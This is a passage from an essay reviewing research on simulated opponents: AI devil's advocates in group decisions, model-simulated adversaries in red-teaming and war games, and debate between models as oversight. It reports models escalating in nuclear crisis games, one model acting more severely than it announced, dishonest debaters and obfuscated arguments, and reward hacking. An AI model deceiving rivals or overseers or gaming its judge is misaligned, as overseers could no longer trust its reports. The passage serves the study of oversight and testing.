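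#### Three seniors and a junior

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus, so the junior had a reason not to annoy them.

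Every group did one task without AI and one with GPT-4o taking part in the chat. In half of the groups, the model posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it objections privately, which the model reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature. The table shows the juniors' average ratings, from 1 to 7.

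| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments plus the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors were happier when the model argued by itself. One said the model's dissent meant they were no longer the only one who stood out. This fits Nemeth's point in the Behavioral Scientist interview that a majority gets its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger, even a wrong one, frees other people to disagree. A model can apparently have this effect without believing anything.

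The model's counterarguments did much less to change the seniors' minds, and they left the groups' decisions largely unchanged. About 80% of those decisions followed the seniors' preference. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors also found the model less credible because they noticed that its position was unclear and shifted with the group's consensus.

The seniors weren't necessarily wrong to ignore it, since the tasks had no correct answer. Lee and colleagues also designed the model to empathise with the majority before questioning it, which made it much gentler than Mill's opponents, who do their utmost. Only 12 juniors experienced each version, so the averages are uncertain.

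*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on 48 people in 12 groups, reported that counterarguments raised satisfaction among both seniors and juniors, with no significant change in how safe people felt. The juniors' average for safety with the AI, 4.08, and its spread are identical in both papers. The two papers probably describe the same 12 groups, so the earlier one shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

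#### Choosing the best candidate

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 414 people in 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Everyone saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each person also saw two that the others didn't. The task had a correct answer, but a group could work it out only by pooling these facts.

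In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by suggesting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It addressed either the whole group or each member privately, and it had no information on how the candidates compared.

All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%), and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either version of the AI facilitator. That is a large improvement, and the facilitator had less information about the candidates than anyone in the chat. But most groups with AI received summaries as well as a devil's advocate message, and Córdova and colleagues didn't test the three kinds of help separately, so the devil's advocate may have contributed a lot or nothing. Groups with AI also sent about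 60% more messages agreeing on a choice, after allowing for how much they talked, which one wouldn't expect from dissent alone.

Another reason not to treat this result as contradicting Nemeth's is that the researchers had arranged the facts so that each member's information pointed to a different candidate. The groups therefore had real disagreement to draw on, like the groups in which Greitemeyer and colleagues found that a devil's advocate helped. A model that interrupts three people who privately favour different candidates has an easier task than one that faces three seniors with the same instructions.

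#### An opponent for designers

Han and Martelaro tested individuals instead of groups. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes, then revise their proposals. Before revising, some students only reflected on their work. Others followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The rest received eight objections, in two rounds, from an AI agent that made each one in the name of a group with a stake in the website. The researchers had adapted the written steps from the agent's instructions, so the last two sets of students worked from the same ideas. They made the agent's tone adversarial because professional designers had told them that the conflict needed to be sharp.

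Students who followed the written steps or faced the agent reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than those who only reflected. Students who faced the agent also generated and discarded more ideas than those who followed the steps. Those facing the agent knew that an AI had written the objections, so an openly artificial opponent can evidently make people rework a plan. However, the agent had the advantage of responding to each student's proposal, and the study didn't include a real resident or city employee making the same complaints.

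### Which of Mill's reasons still apply

People who hold a view still know things that models don't, including the narrow points and personal experiences that models mostly left out of their essays and comments on regulations. This matters less when the group already has the missing knowledge, as in the hiring task, where the model only had to get people to share it. But if nobody on a town's planning team remembers the last street closure, prompting the team won't supply that knowledge.

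Belief seems to matter less for an opponent's effort, because users can largely set how hard a model argues with a prompt. Han and Martelaro's agent was harsh and Lee and colleagues' agent was mild, and both were following instructions. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued no less thoroughly against their measured beliefs than for them, though they won less often. Han and Martelaro also note that a person who keeps playing devil's advocate risks being disliked or isolated, and may argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold. A model doesn't face that social risk. But a sincere opponent usually keeps the same position from one message to the next, and the seniors noticed when the model didn't.

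Mill's point about a serious hearing is the hardest for a model to overcome. In Nemeth's second experiment, dissent lost its benefit when the dissenter had been asked to dissent, as every simulated opponent has been. The seniors who ignored the AI's messages fit this pattern. But the research reported by Stanford found that readers were more open to opposing political views when they thought an AI had written them. The two results could both be right. A reader alone with a message may be glad that nobody is trying to win, while a senior with two allies and a decision to make can dismiss a machine without social consequences. Testing this would require giving the same words to a person and a model, which none of the group experiments did.

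People who hold a view are also still the best judges of whether a reply answers their objection. Models did poorly at identifying which replies had changed people's minds on ChangeMyView, so model output that accepts a reply is weak evidence that the real opponent would accept it.

Nemeth's findings suggest that someone working alone may become surer of a position by answering simulated objections to it. A councillor who answers ten in an evening, for example, may mostly rehearse her reasons for the closure. It is encouraging that the design students reconsidered their work, but they had only a first draft and had not publicly committed to it.

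### Whether to hide the assignment

A user knows that she prompted the model to object, but an organisation could hide the prompt from its staff. A planning department could present a model's objections to its team as a letter from a resident, or have a colleague read them out as her own opinion. Nemeth's experiments suggest that this would work, because participants thought harder about a scripted objection when they believed that someone meant it.

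The closest test with a model did the reverse, presenting a real person's dissent as the machine's. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Amplifying Minority Voices* to protect people with unpopular opinions, and expected it to make them feel safer. In the later experiment, juniors who had this option felt the least safe. They watched the seniors ignore their objections as machine output and couldn't claim them as their own. Several participants said they might have paid more attention to the messages if a person had appeared to write them. The label therefore seems to matter, but these comments are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only the label.

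Even if hiding the assignment made people think harder, it would mislead them about something relevant. When a colleague sincerely opposes a plan, the team learns her argument and also learns that an informed person finds it convincing. Her conviction is a good reason to look again, since she may know something she hasn't explained, and residents may well agree with her. If a model wrote the objection without the team knowing, the team still has the argument but wrongly believes that a colleague is convinced by it. The team might then drop a sound plan to satisfy an opponent who doesn't exist. If people found out, they would have reason to suspect the next colleague who really disagreed, which would weaken sincere dissent, the kind that works best.

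There are honest ways to get some of the same attention. Lee and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, making everyone write a short reply to each of the model's counterarguments before the group votes, so that nobody can scroll past them. A group can also use the model to find objections and then look for someone who holds them. The Catholic Church did something similar after it abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it asked Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had publicly called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, and Nemeth only suspects that hearing it improved the decision. A town can do the same more easily by showing the model's list to a few shop owners and asking which objections they would stand up and make.

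## Simulated adversaries in red-teaming and war games

A shop owner can read a model's list of objections and point out the ones she would make, but a fraudster or a hostile government won't help a defender in this way. Organisations therefore use red-teaming to test their defences. Militaries do something similar in war games, where people play the leaders or commanders in an imagined conflict.

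Suppose a retailer wants to test a customer-service chatbot before releasing it, and its staff worry most about customers who talk the chatbot into refunds they aren't owed. A useful simulated adversary needs aims other than the ones the staff have in mind, such as getting another customer's address or an embarrassing reply to post online. It should also try tactics the staff haven't thought of, because they have presumably dealt with the rest. And it has to adapt, because a real fraudster looks for a new weakness once the retailer fixes the old one, which a fixed list of test questions can't do.

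Intelligence analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the mistake of assuming that an adversary reasons as you do. A government that would never risk a war over a small island may assume that its rival wouldn't either. In a simulation, the user may write this mistake into the prompt ("the fraudster wants a refund"), or the model may fill in whatever the prompt leaves open with its own default reasoning.

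### Experts and models in a crisis over Taiwan

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played a war game in 48 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the president on how to respond and when a new AI weapon may fire. By the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the team must respond to China's reaction. The two moves offer 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with a single model writing the discussion of a whole six-person team and then the team's decisions.

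GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the newer models weren't closer to the experts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the study as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the results are more mixed. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. The researchers scored each team's aggressiveness by subtracting its calming actions from its aggressive ones. The score rose with the length of simulated discussion the researchers requested. Longer discussions brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts.

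The researchers described the players on a team as all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths, but this made no measurable difference to any model's decisions. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with one another, even when the prompt told them to.

These models are now old, and having one model write all six parts may have made the players more alike. The models also played American officials, so the study shows how well they simulate a defender's own side. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models played rival countries, with eight countries in each game. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a game.

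### Nuclear crises between models

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One was a cautious president with better technology, and the other was a premier with a larger army, whom the briefing called unpredictable. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast their rival's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored as 1,000.

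At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that concede something to the rival. Models were much milder when they played villains and customers. The rules explain part of the difference, because the side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. No people played, so the games can't show whether humans would have been gentler under the same rules.

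Deadlines changed the results a great deal. The table leaves out the games that models played against their own copies.

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained, and the median of its most severe action in each game was 175. In games with a deadline, the median was 900. Those games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it too restrained to simulate a dangerous adversary.

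The games also include a good example of a model mirror-imaging. Once Claude had moved beyond low-level actions, it usually acted more severely than it had announced. GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude had meant to keep its word and failed. Payne calls this projection, since GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced and apparently didn't consider that its rival might be deceiving it. The evidence that Claude meant to deceive comes from its written reasoning, which may not reflect how it chose. Still, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' next actions by 43 points on average, as one would expect from a restrained player that assumes others are restrained too.

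Claude made a different mistake when it was close to victory and one turn from a deadline. It took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened all-out nuclear war and won. Claude had read its rival's record correctly but hadn't allowed for what GPT-5.2 might do with nothing left to lose. Defenders who study an adversary's past behaviour can make the same mistake, so they should rehearse against one who is running out of time.

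### Comparisons with human players

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with students at American universities in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group of students played one country or organisation and made three decisions per round, each with three to six options. The models matched between 25% and 54% of the students' choices in the first round and between 16% and 33% in the second. Picking at random would match between about 17% and 33%, so the models did little or no better than chance in the second round.

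The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The students discussed the results of the first round before starting the second, while the prompt required each model to plan both rounds in one answer. The prompt also included instructions to act as an analyst who decides for every side, which encourages mirror-imaging because the same reasoning produces both the move and the reply.

About a third of the models' explanations appealed mainly to stability and de-escalation, and Solopova and colleagues report little adversarial reasoning. However, they count appeals to deterrence and the balance of power as stability and de-escalation, so that third probably includes some adversarial reasoning.

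Models can also play better than the people they stand in for. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), 411 people and four models played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple computer players, each with an exploitable pattern. Against those that followed fixed rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, probably because they found the patterns sooner.

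The researchers then searched for the simplest program that predicted each kind of player well. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models also tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 was more detailed still. These programs are possible explanations of the players' choices, and the one for people describes average players rather than experts. If the programs are roughly right, a model may exploit a regularity in a defence that most human adversaries would overlook, which would make it better at testing the defence but worse at predicting what those adversaries will do.

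People and models both did worse against computer players that adapted to them. None of the programs accounted for an opponent who was predicting the player in return, although fraudsters and fraud teams constantly try to predict each other.

A simulated adversary's behavior also depends on which company developed the model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models play purely competitive games similarly, staying close to what game theory recommends. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size or generation did. A defender who uses only one model may therefore mistake the effects of its developer's training for traits of the adversary.

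### Whether newer models play different characters differently

Newer models respond to the character in the prompt, but often less than the description suggests. Payne reports that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. Gemini wrote about unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, sometimes borrowing phrases from the premier's briefing. GPT-5.2 also played the premier in several games but never wrote about this strategy.

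In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how a character's personality and goals affect a model's choices. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also had the model choose with the personality and goals removed, leaving only the character's name, location and memories. A judge model then rated both actions on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line, such as by using force or deception.

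Giving the model a character demonstrably changed fewer than one in five of its decisions. In about three quarters of decisions, the model's default choice was already something the character might do. In about one in six, the model waited by default where the character would have pressed on. The most common ending was a standstill, and only seven of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. Fiction writers prefer eventful endings, so real people might also wait more than the original characters did, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the model with and without the character.

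When the researchers interviewed the characters, the models gave nearly perfect answers about who they were, but good answers didn't predict how much the character affected the decisions. Questioning a simulated fraudster about its aims is therefore a poor way to check whether it will pursue them. The models did better when a character clearly called for crossing a line, and five of the six models crossed it about 80% of the time. So a ruthless adversary may be easier to simulate than one who is only persistent.

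Turning the character into rules before play begins can help. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) used models to convert 50 characters into priorities for a board game similar to Risk, such as whether to attack the strongest player. The priorities barely differed between characters when the models set them directly. When the models instead answered a personality questionnaire in character, and a fixed formula turned the answers into priorities, the differences were larger and matched the characters better. The retailer could likewise specify how much risk its simulated fraudster will accept, and what would make it give up and try a different shop.

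Other evidence suggests that character matters more when it bears directly on the choice. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) reports that, in simulations of a group game called Port of Mars, changing how the leader weighed personal gain against the group's interests changed how often the group survived.

Models also respond strongly to the rules of a game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games in which each player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary two-player games, 42.5% of the games in which players could exchange messages, and all of the games in which they knew there would be exactly ten periods. A defender who wants a wide range of adversaries should therefore vary the adversary's situation as well as its personality.

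### Looking for failures in AI systems

In red-teaming of AI systems, testers try to make a system do something its developer doesn't want. A tester may be a person, a model told only to look for failures, or a model told to look for them while playing a particular kind of user, such as a retired nurse or an impatient teenager. The range of problems testers find is a better measure than the number of successful attempts, because a tester who triggers the same failure 500 times has found one problem.

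For example, suppose human testers find 20 kinds of failure in the retailer's chatbot and an automated tester finds 30, with 12 in common. The automated tester finds more kinds overall, but only 60% of those the human testers found. The retailer would miss eight kinds of failure if it used only the automated tester, and 18 if it used only people.

In the study of public comments on draft regulations, personas helped GPT-5-mini cover more of the real objections, though its claims almost never cited personal experience. If red-teaming is similar, personas will widen the range of problems found, but a nurse who has used a system through a month of night shifts will know of failures that a simulated nurse won't find. *ANIMASK* found that personas seldom change the model's choices, and if that holds in red-teaming, 20 personas won't search like 20 different people.

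Some evidence from product testing is more encouraging. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated users rated home and car assistants, and their satisfaction differed according to the preferences in their personas. Several of these differences appeared whether GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash played the users, but the results of a task about a breakfast stop depended on the model. Repeating a test with another company's model is an easy way to spot the quirks of a single model. It won't reveal mistakes that all three models share, so the developer needs real users to find those.

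### Finding a failure and finding none

When a model tests the retailer's chatbot, it simulates only the adversary. If the chatbot gives out a customer's address, the failure is real, even if no actual fraudster would have asked in that way. The staff should check that the address is genuine and that the failure happens again, but they don't need to judge whether the adversary was realistic until they decide which failures are likely enough to fix first.

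A war game provides weaker evidence because it simulates the battlefield as well as the opponent. If a model defeats a plan with a surprise attack, the plan has failed only under the game's rules, and experts still have to judge whether the attack would work in reality. Likewise, if a model simulates an objection to a street closure, the town has to check that objection against the facts.

When a simulated adversary finds nothing, the result is only as good as the adversary. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that its chatbot has a serious flaw, and a test would find such a flaw 30% of the time. If one test finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to

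(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41

The retailer should be only slightly more confident than before. A confirmed failure, by contrast, would have settled the question.

### When repetition helps

Testers can run a simulated adversary many times. Payne points out that models can play thousands of games, while the war game with human experts needed 214 people to produce 48 teams' decisions. Repetition helps when failures depend on chance. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to an ordinary question once in a thousand times, a single test will almost certainly miss it, but 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of catching it.

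Repeating a test helps much less if the simulated adversary misses the same flaws every time. The 30% in the example could be the chance that each test finds any given flaw. It could also be an average, where half of the possible flaws have a 60% chance of being found in each test and the other half have none because the model never generates the relevant aim. The table shows how likely a flaw is to remain in each case if every test finds nothing.

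| Tests that found nothing | Every flaw can be found | Half of flaws are in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 10 | 3% | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 33% |

After one test, the two cases look the same. After ten, the retailer is either nearly safe or still has a one-in-three chance of a serious flaw, and it can't find out which by running more of the same tests.

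*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives an extreme example of a model repeating itself. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. People's first guesses vary widely around a mean of about 37. A Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters answered 44.44 at every temperature, so running it a thousand times would have revealed almost nothing about how people play.

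In general, raising the temperature of Qwen models mostly scattered their answers around the same guess. Combining models of different sizes and settings worked better, raising the relative spread of guesses from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. These are small, old models, and a wide spread of guesses isn't the same as a wide range of attacks. But the result fits the earlier finding that several models together cover more human arguments than any one of them does.

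A red team with money for 10,000 tests should therefore spend much of it on varying the models, aims, deadlines and rules, and let the adversary see how the defence has responded so that it can adapt. The team can also measure what the adversary misses. If human testers have already found 20 failures in an older version of the chatbot, the team can run the simulated adversary on that version without telling it what they found. If it finds 15 of the 20, the team can place some trust in it when it finds nothing in the new version. If it finds only six, the retailer should look at what the other 14 have in common and have human testers search for failures of that kind.

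## Debate between models as a method of oversight

Many AI outputs are hard to check. A manager who asks a model whether a 200-page contract is safe to sign may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and the people who rate such answers during the model's training may have the same problem. Debate gives whoever is judging the answer a second model, as capable as the first, that looks for flaws in it.

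### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game with five steps:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most true and useful things.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

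"AI Safety via Debate" proposed debate as a game for training models. An agent plays against itself many times, as AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, a user can take the agent's first answer without holding a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where a user should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The user might not have thought of the passport but can easily judge Bob's last remark. The agents don't discuss beaches or prices, because each should pick the argument that decides the question. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would be admitting that Alaska had lost.

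Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, an agent does best by telling the truth, because a good opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test by experiment in each setting.

They also give a mathematical argument for why a weak judge might be enough. Let the judge be a fast computer program *H* that reads a question *q* and some statements and outputs 1 if it accepts Alice's answer. In a debate with one statement each, Alice can win if

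∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

This means there is an argument *x* she can make that holds up for every reply *y* Bob could make. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer every question in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check one agent's answer can only answer questions in the class NP, which most computer scientists think is much smaller.

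Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice says 78,500, and Bob asks for the count in each half of the range. At least one of those two counts must also be wrong, so Bob picks it and asks Alice to split that range too. After about 20 splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, so the judge can catch the lie by checking that number instead of counting all the primes.

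Irving and colleagues call these results analogies because human judges aren't programs and trained models don't play perfectly. In their only experiment, two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. With six pixels revealed, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What the opponent and the judge must do

A debate exposes a wrong answer only if the opponent can find the flaw, has a reason to mention it, and explains it in a way the judge can check. Suppose an opponent finds the flaw in 80% of wrong answers and mentions 90% of the flaws it finds, and the judge recognises 70% of those. The debate then exposes about half of the wrong answers (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

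On a factual question, the opponent doesn't need to resemble any real person. It only needs arguments that are strong because they are correct. If clause 14 of the contract lets the supplier triple the price, it doesn't matter whether the manager's lawyer would have noticed it or how she would have phrased the objection. Covering every objection also matters less, since one decisive flaw is enough.

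### Arguments too long to refute

Even a debater as capable as its dishonest opponent may be unable to find the flaw in the opponent's argument. In the original theory of debate, the honest side sometimes needed an infeasible amount of computation to defend the truth. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even when the dishonest side uses exponentially many.

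A harder problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with, say, 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but has to challenge a particular step, and a random guess will be right 1% of the time. If the guess is wrong, a judge who treats an unrefuted argument as proven will accept the false conclusion.

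Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the opponent to find the wrong step. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then has to argue that particular estimates are too high or too low. If the estimator gives each of 100 independent claims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion while accepting that any given claim is probably true. A prover that doesn't know where the mistake is will struggle to show that the estimates are wrong.

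The method needs conclusions that don't depend on tiny errors in the estimates. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct instead of 99%, the chance that the whole argument holds rises from 37% to 90%, but few estimators could reliably tell 99% from 99.9%. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play this game on long reasoning questions with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

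### Judges who can't see the evidence

The early successes came from reading tests in which the debaters had read a story and the judge hadn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can question the model.

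| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model expected to work best. In debates, this helped the side with the correct answer more, so the judges became more accurate, but in consultancy it made them less accurate. These results are good evidence for the central claim in a setting where a quotation can settle the dispute and software guarantees that the quotation is real.

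Debate helped much less when judges could see everything the debaters saw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weaker models as judges of mathematics, code and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Debate also didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit must therefore have come from passing on evidence the judge couldn't see, which someone who has the whole contract doesn't need.

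### People and models as judges of scientific claims

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges who already had an opinion. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. For example, one true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one paired with it is that the government only paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and about half of them started with a false belief about the general topic.

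The study included 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, and people who are partly guessing tend to move towards 50% on a second try. In three other groups that read debates, accuracy rose by 11, 8 and 4 points, but none of those gains was statistically significant on its own. An effect of around ten points seems more likely. Judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, which makes them weak overseers, though those who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate were right 74% of the time.

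The results for model judges were mixed. The table shows judges that had received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already got most of the answers right, so debate left little room for improvement. The researchers also told some judges to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, about as much as people did. The paper's title is therefore too harsh on models. But Gemma's result is a warning that a judge that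 can't evaluate the arguments may do worse with a debate than without one.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate works. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

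They scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had worked through the problem instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
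|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. The last two differences could be due to chance.

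In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once it had a critic. Both conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough, and five pairs is a small sample. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

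The critic's first statement gave almost all the benefit. Judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Someone who wants a model's answer checked can therefore ask an independent critic once instead of running a full debate. The critic helped mostly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers, which matters in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

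### Assigned and chosen positions

Khan et al. and Carro et al. assigned each debater an answer, while Elasky et al. let the proposer defend its own solution and let the critic agree with it. This difference matters when debate is compared with consultancy. Suppose a consultant would choose the right answer 90% of the time and the judge always believes it. The judge is then right 90% of the time if the consultant chooses its answer, but only 50% of the time if a researcher assigns it the wrong answer in half the cases, which makes debate look impressive by comparison. Improving on a consultant that chose its own answer is therefore harder and more informative about ordinary use.

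Assigning answers is still useful because it lets researchers imitate a deceptive model, which would defend answers it knows to be wrong. The imitation is imperfect because a model told to defend a falsehood may do it badly, as Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment on belief suggested. A deceptive model could also choose the falsehood that is hardest to refute, whereas an assigned debater has to defend the one the researchers wrote. Good results with assigned falsehoods are therefore weak evidence that debate would work in the worst case.

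Letting the critic choose to agree with a correct answer also removes its need to invent a flaw, which it would have if it could win only when the judge rejected the answer.

### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues had proposed training models to debate, but most of these experiments only prompted them to do so. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, on the same kind of reading test that Khan and colleagues used.

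Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether debate improves the answers themselves. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the ordinary method, the model writes a solution and its reward is the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour. In debate, the same model also plays a critic, which receives the remaining share. If six verdicts favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The training never used the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to measure what the model had learned.

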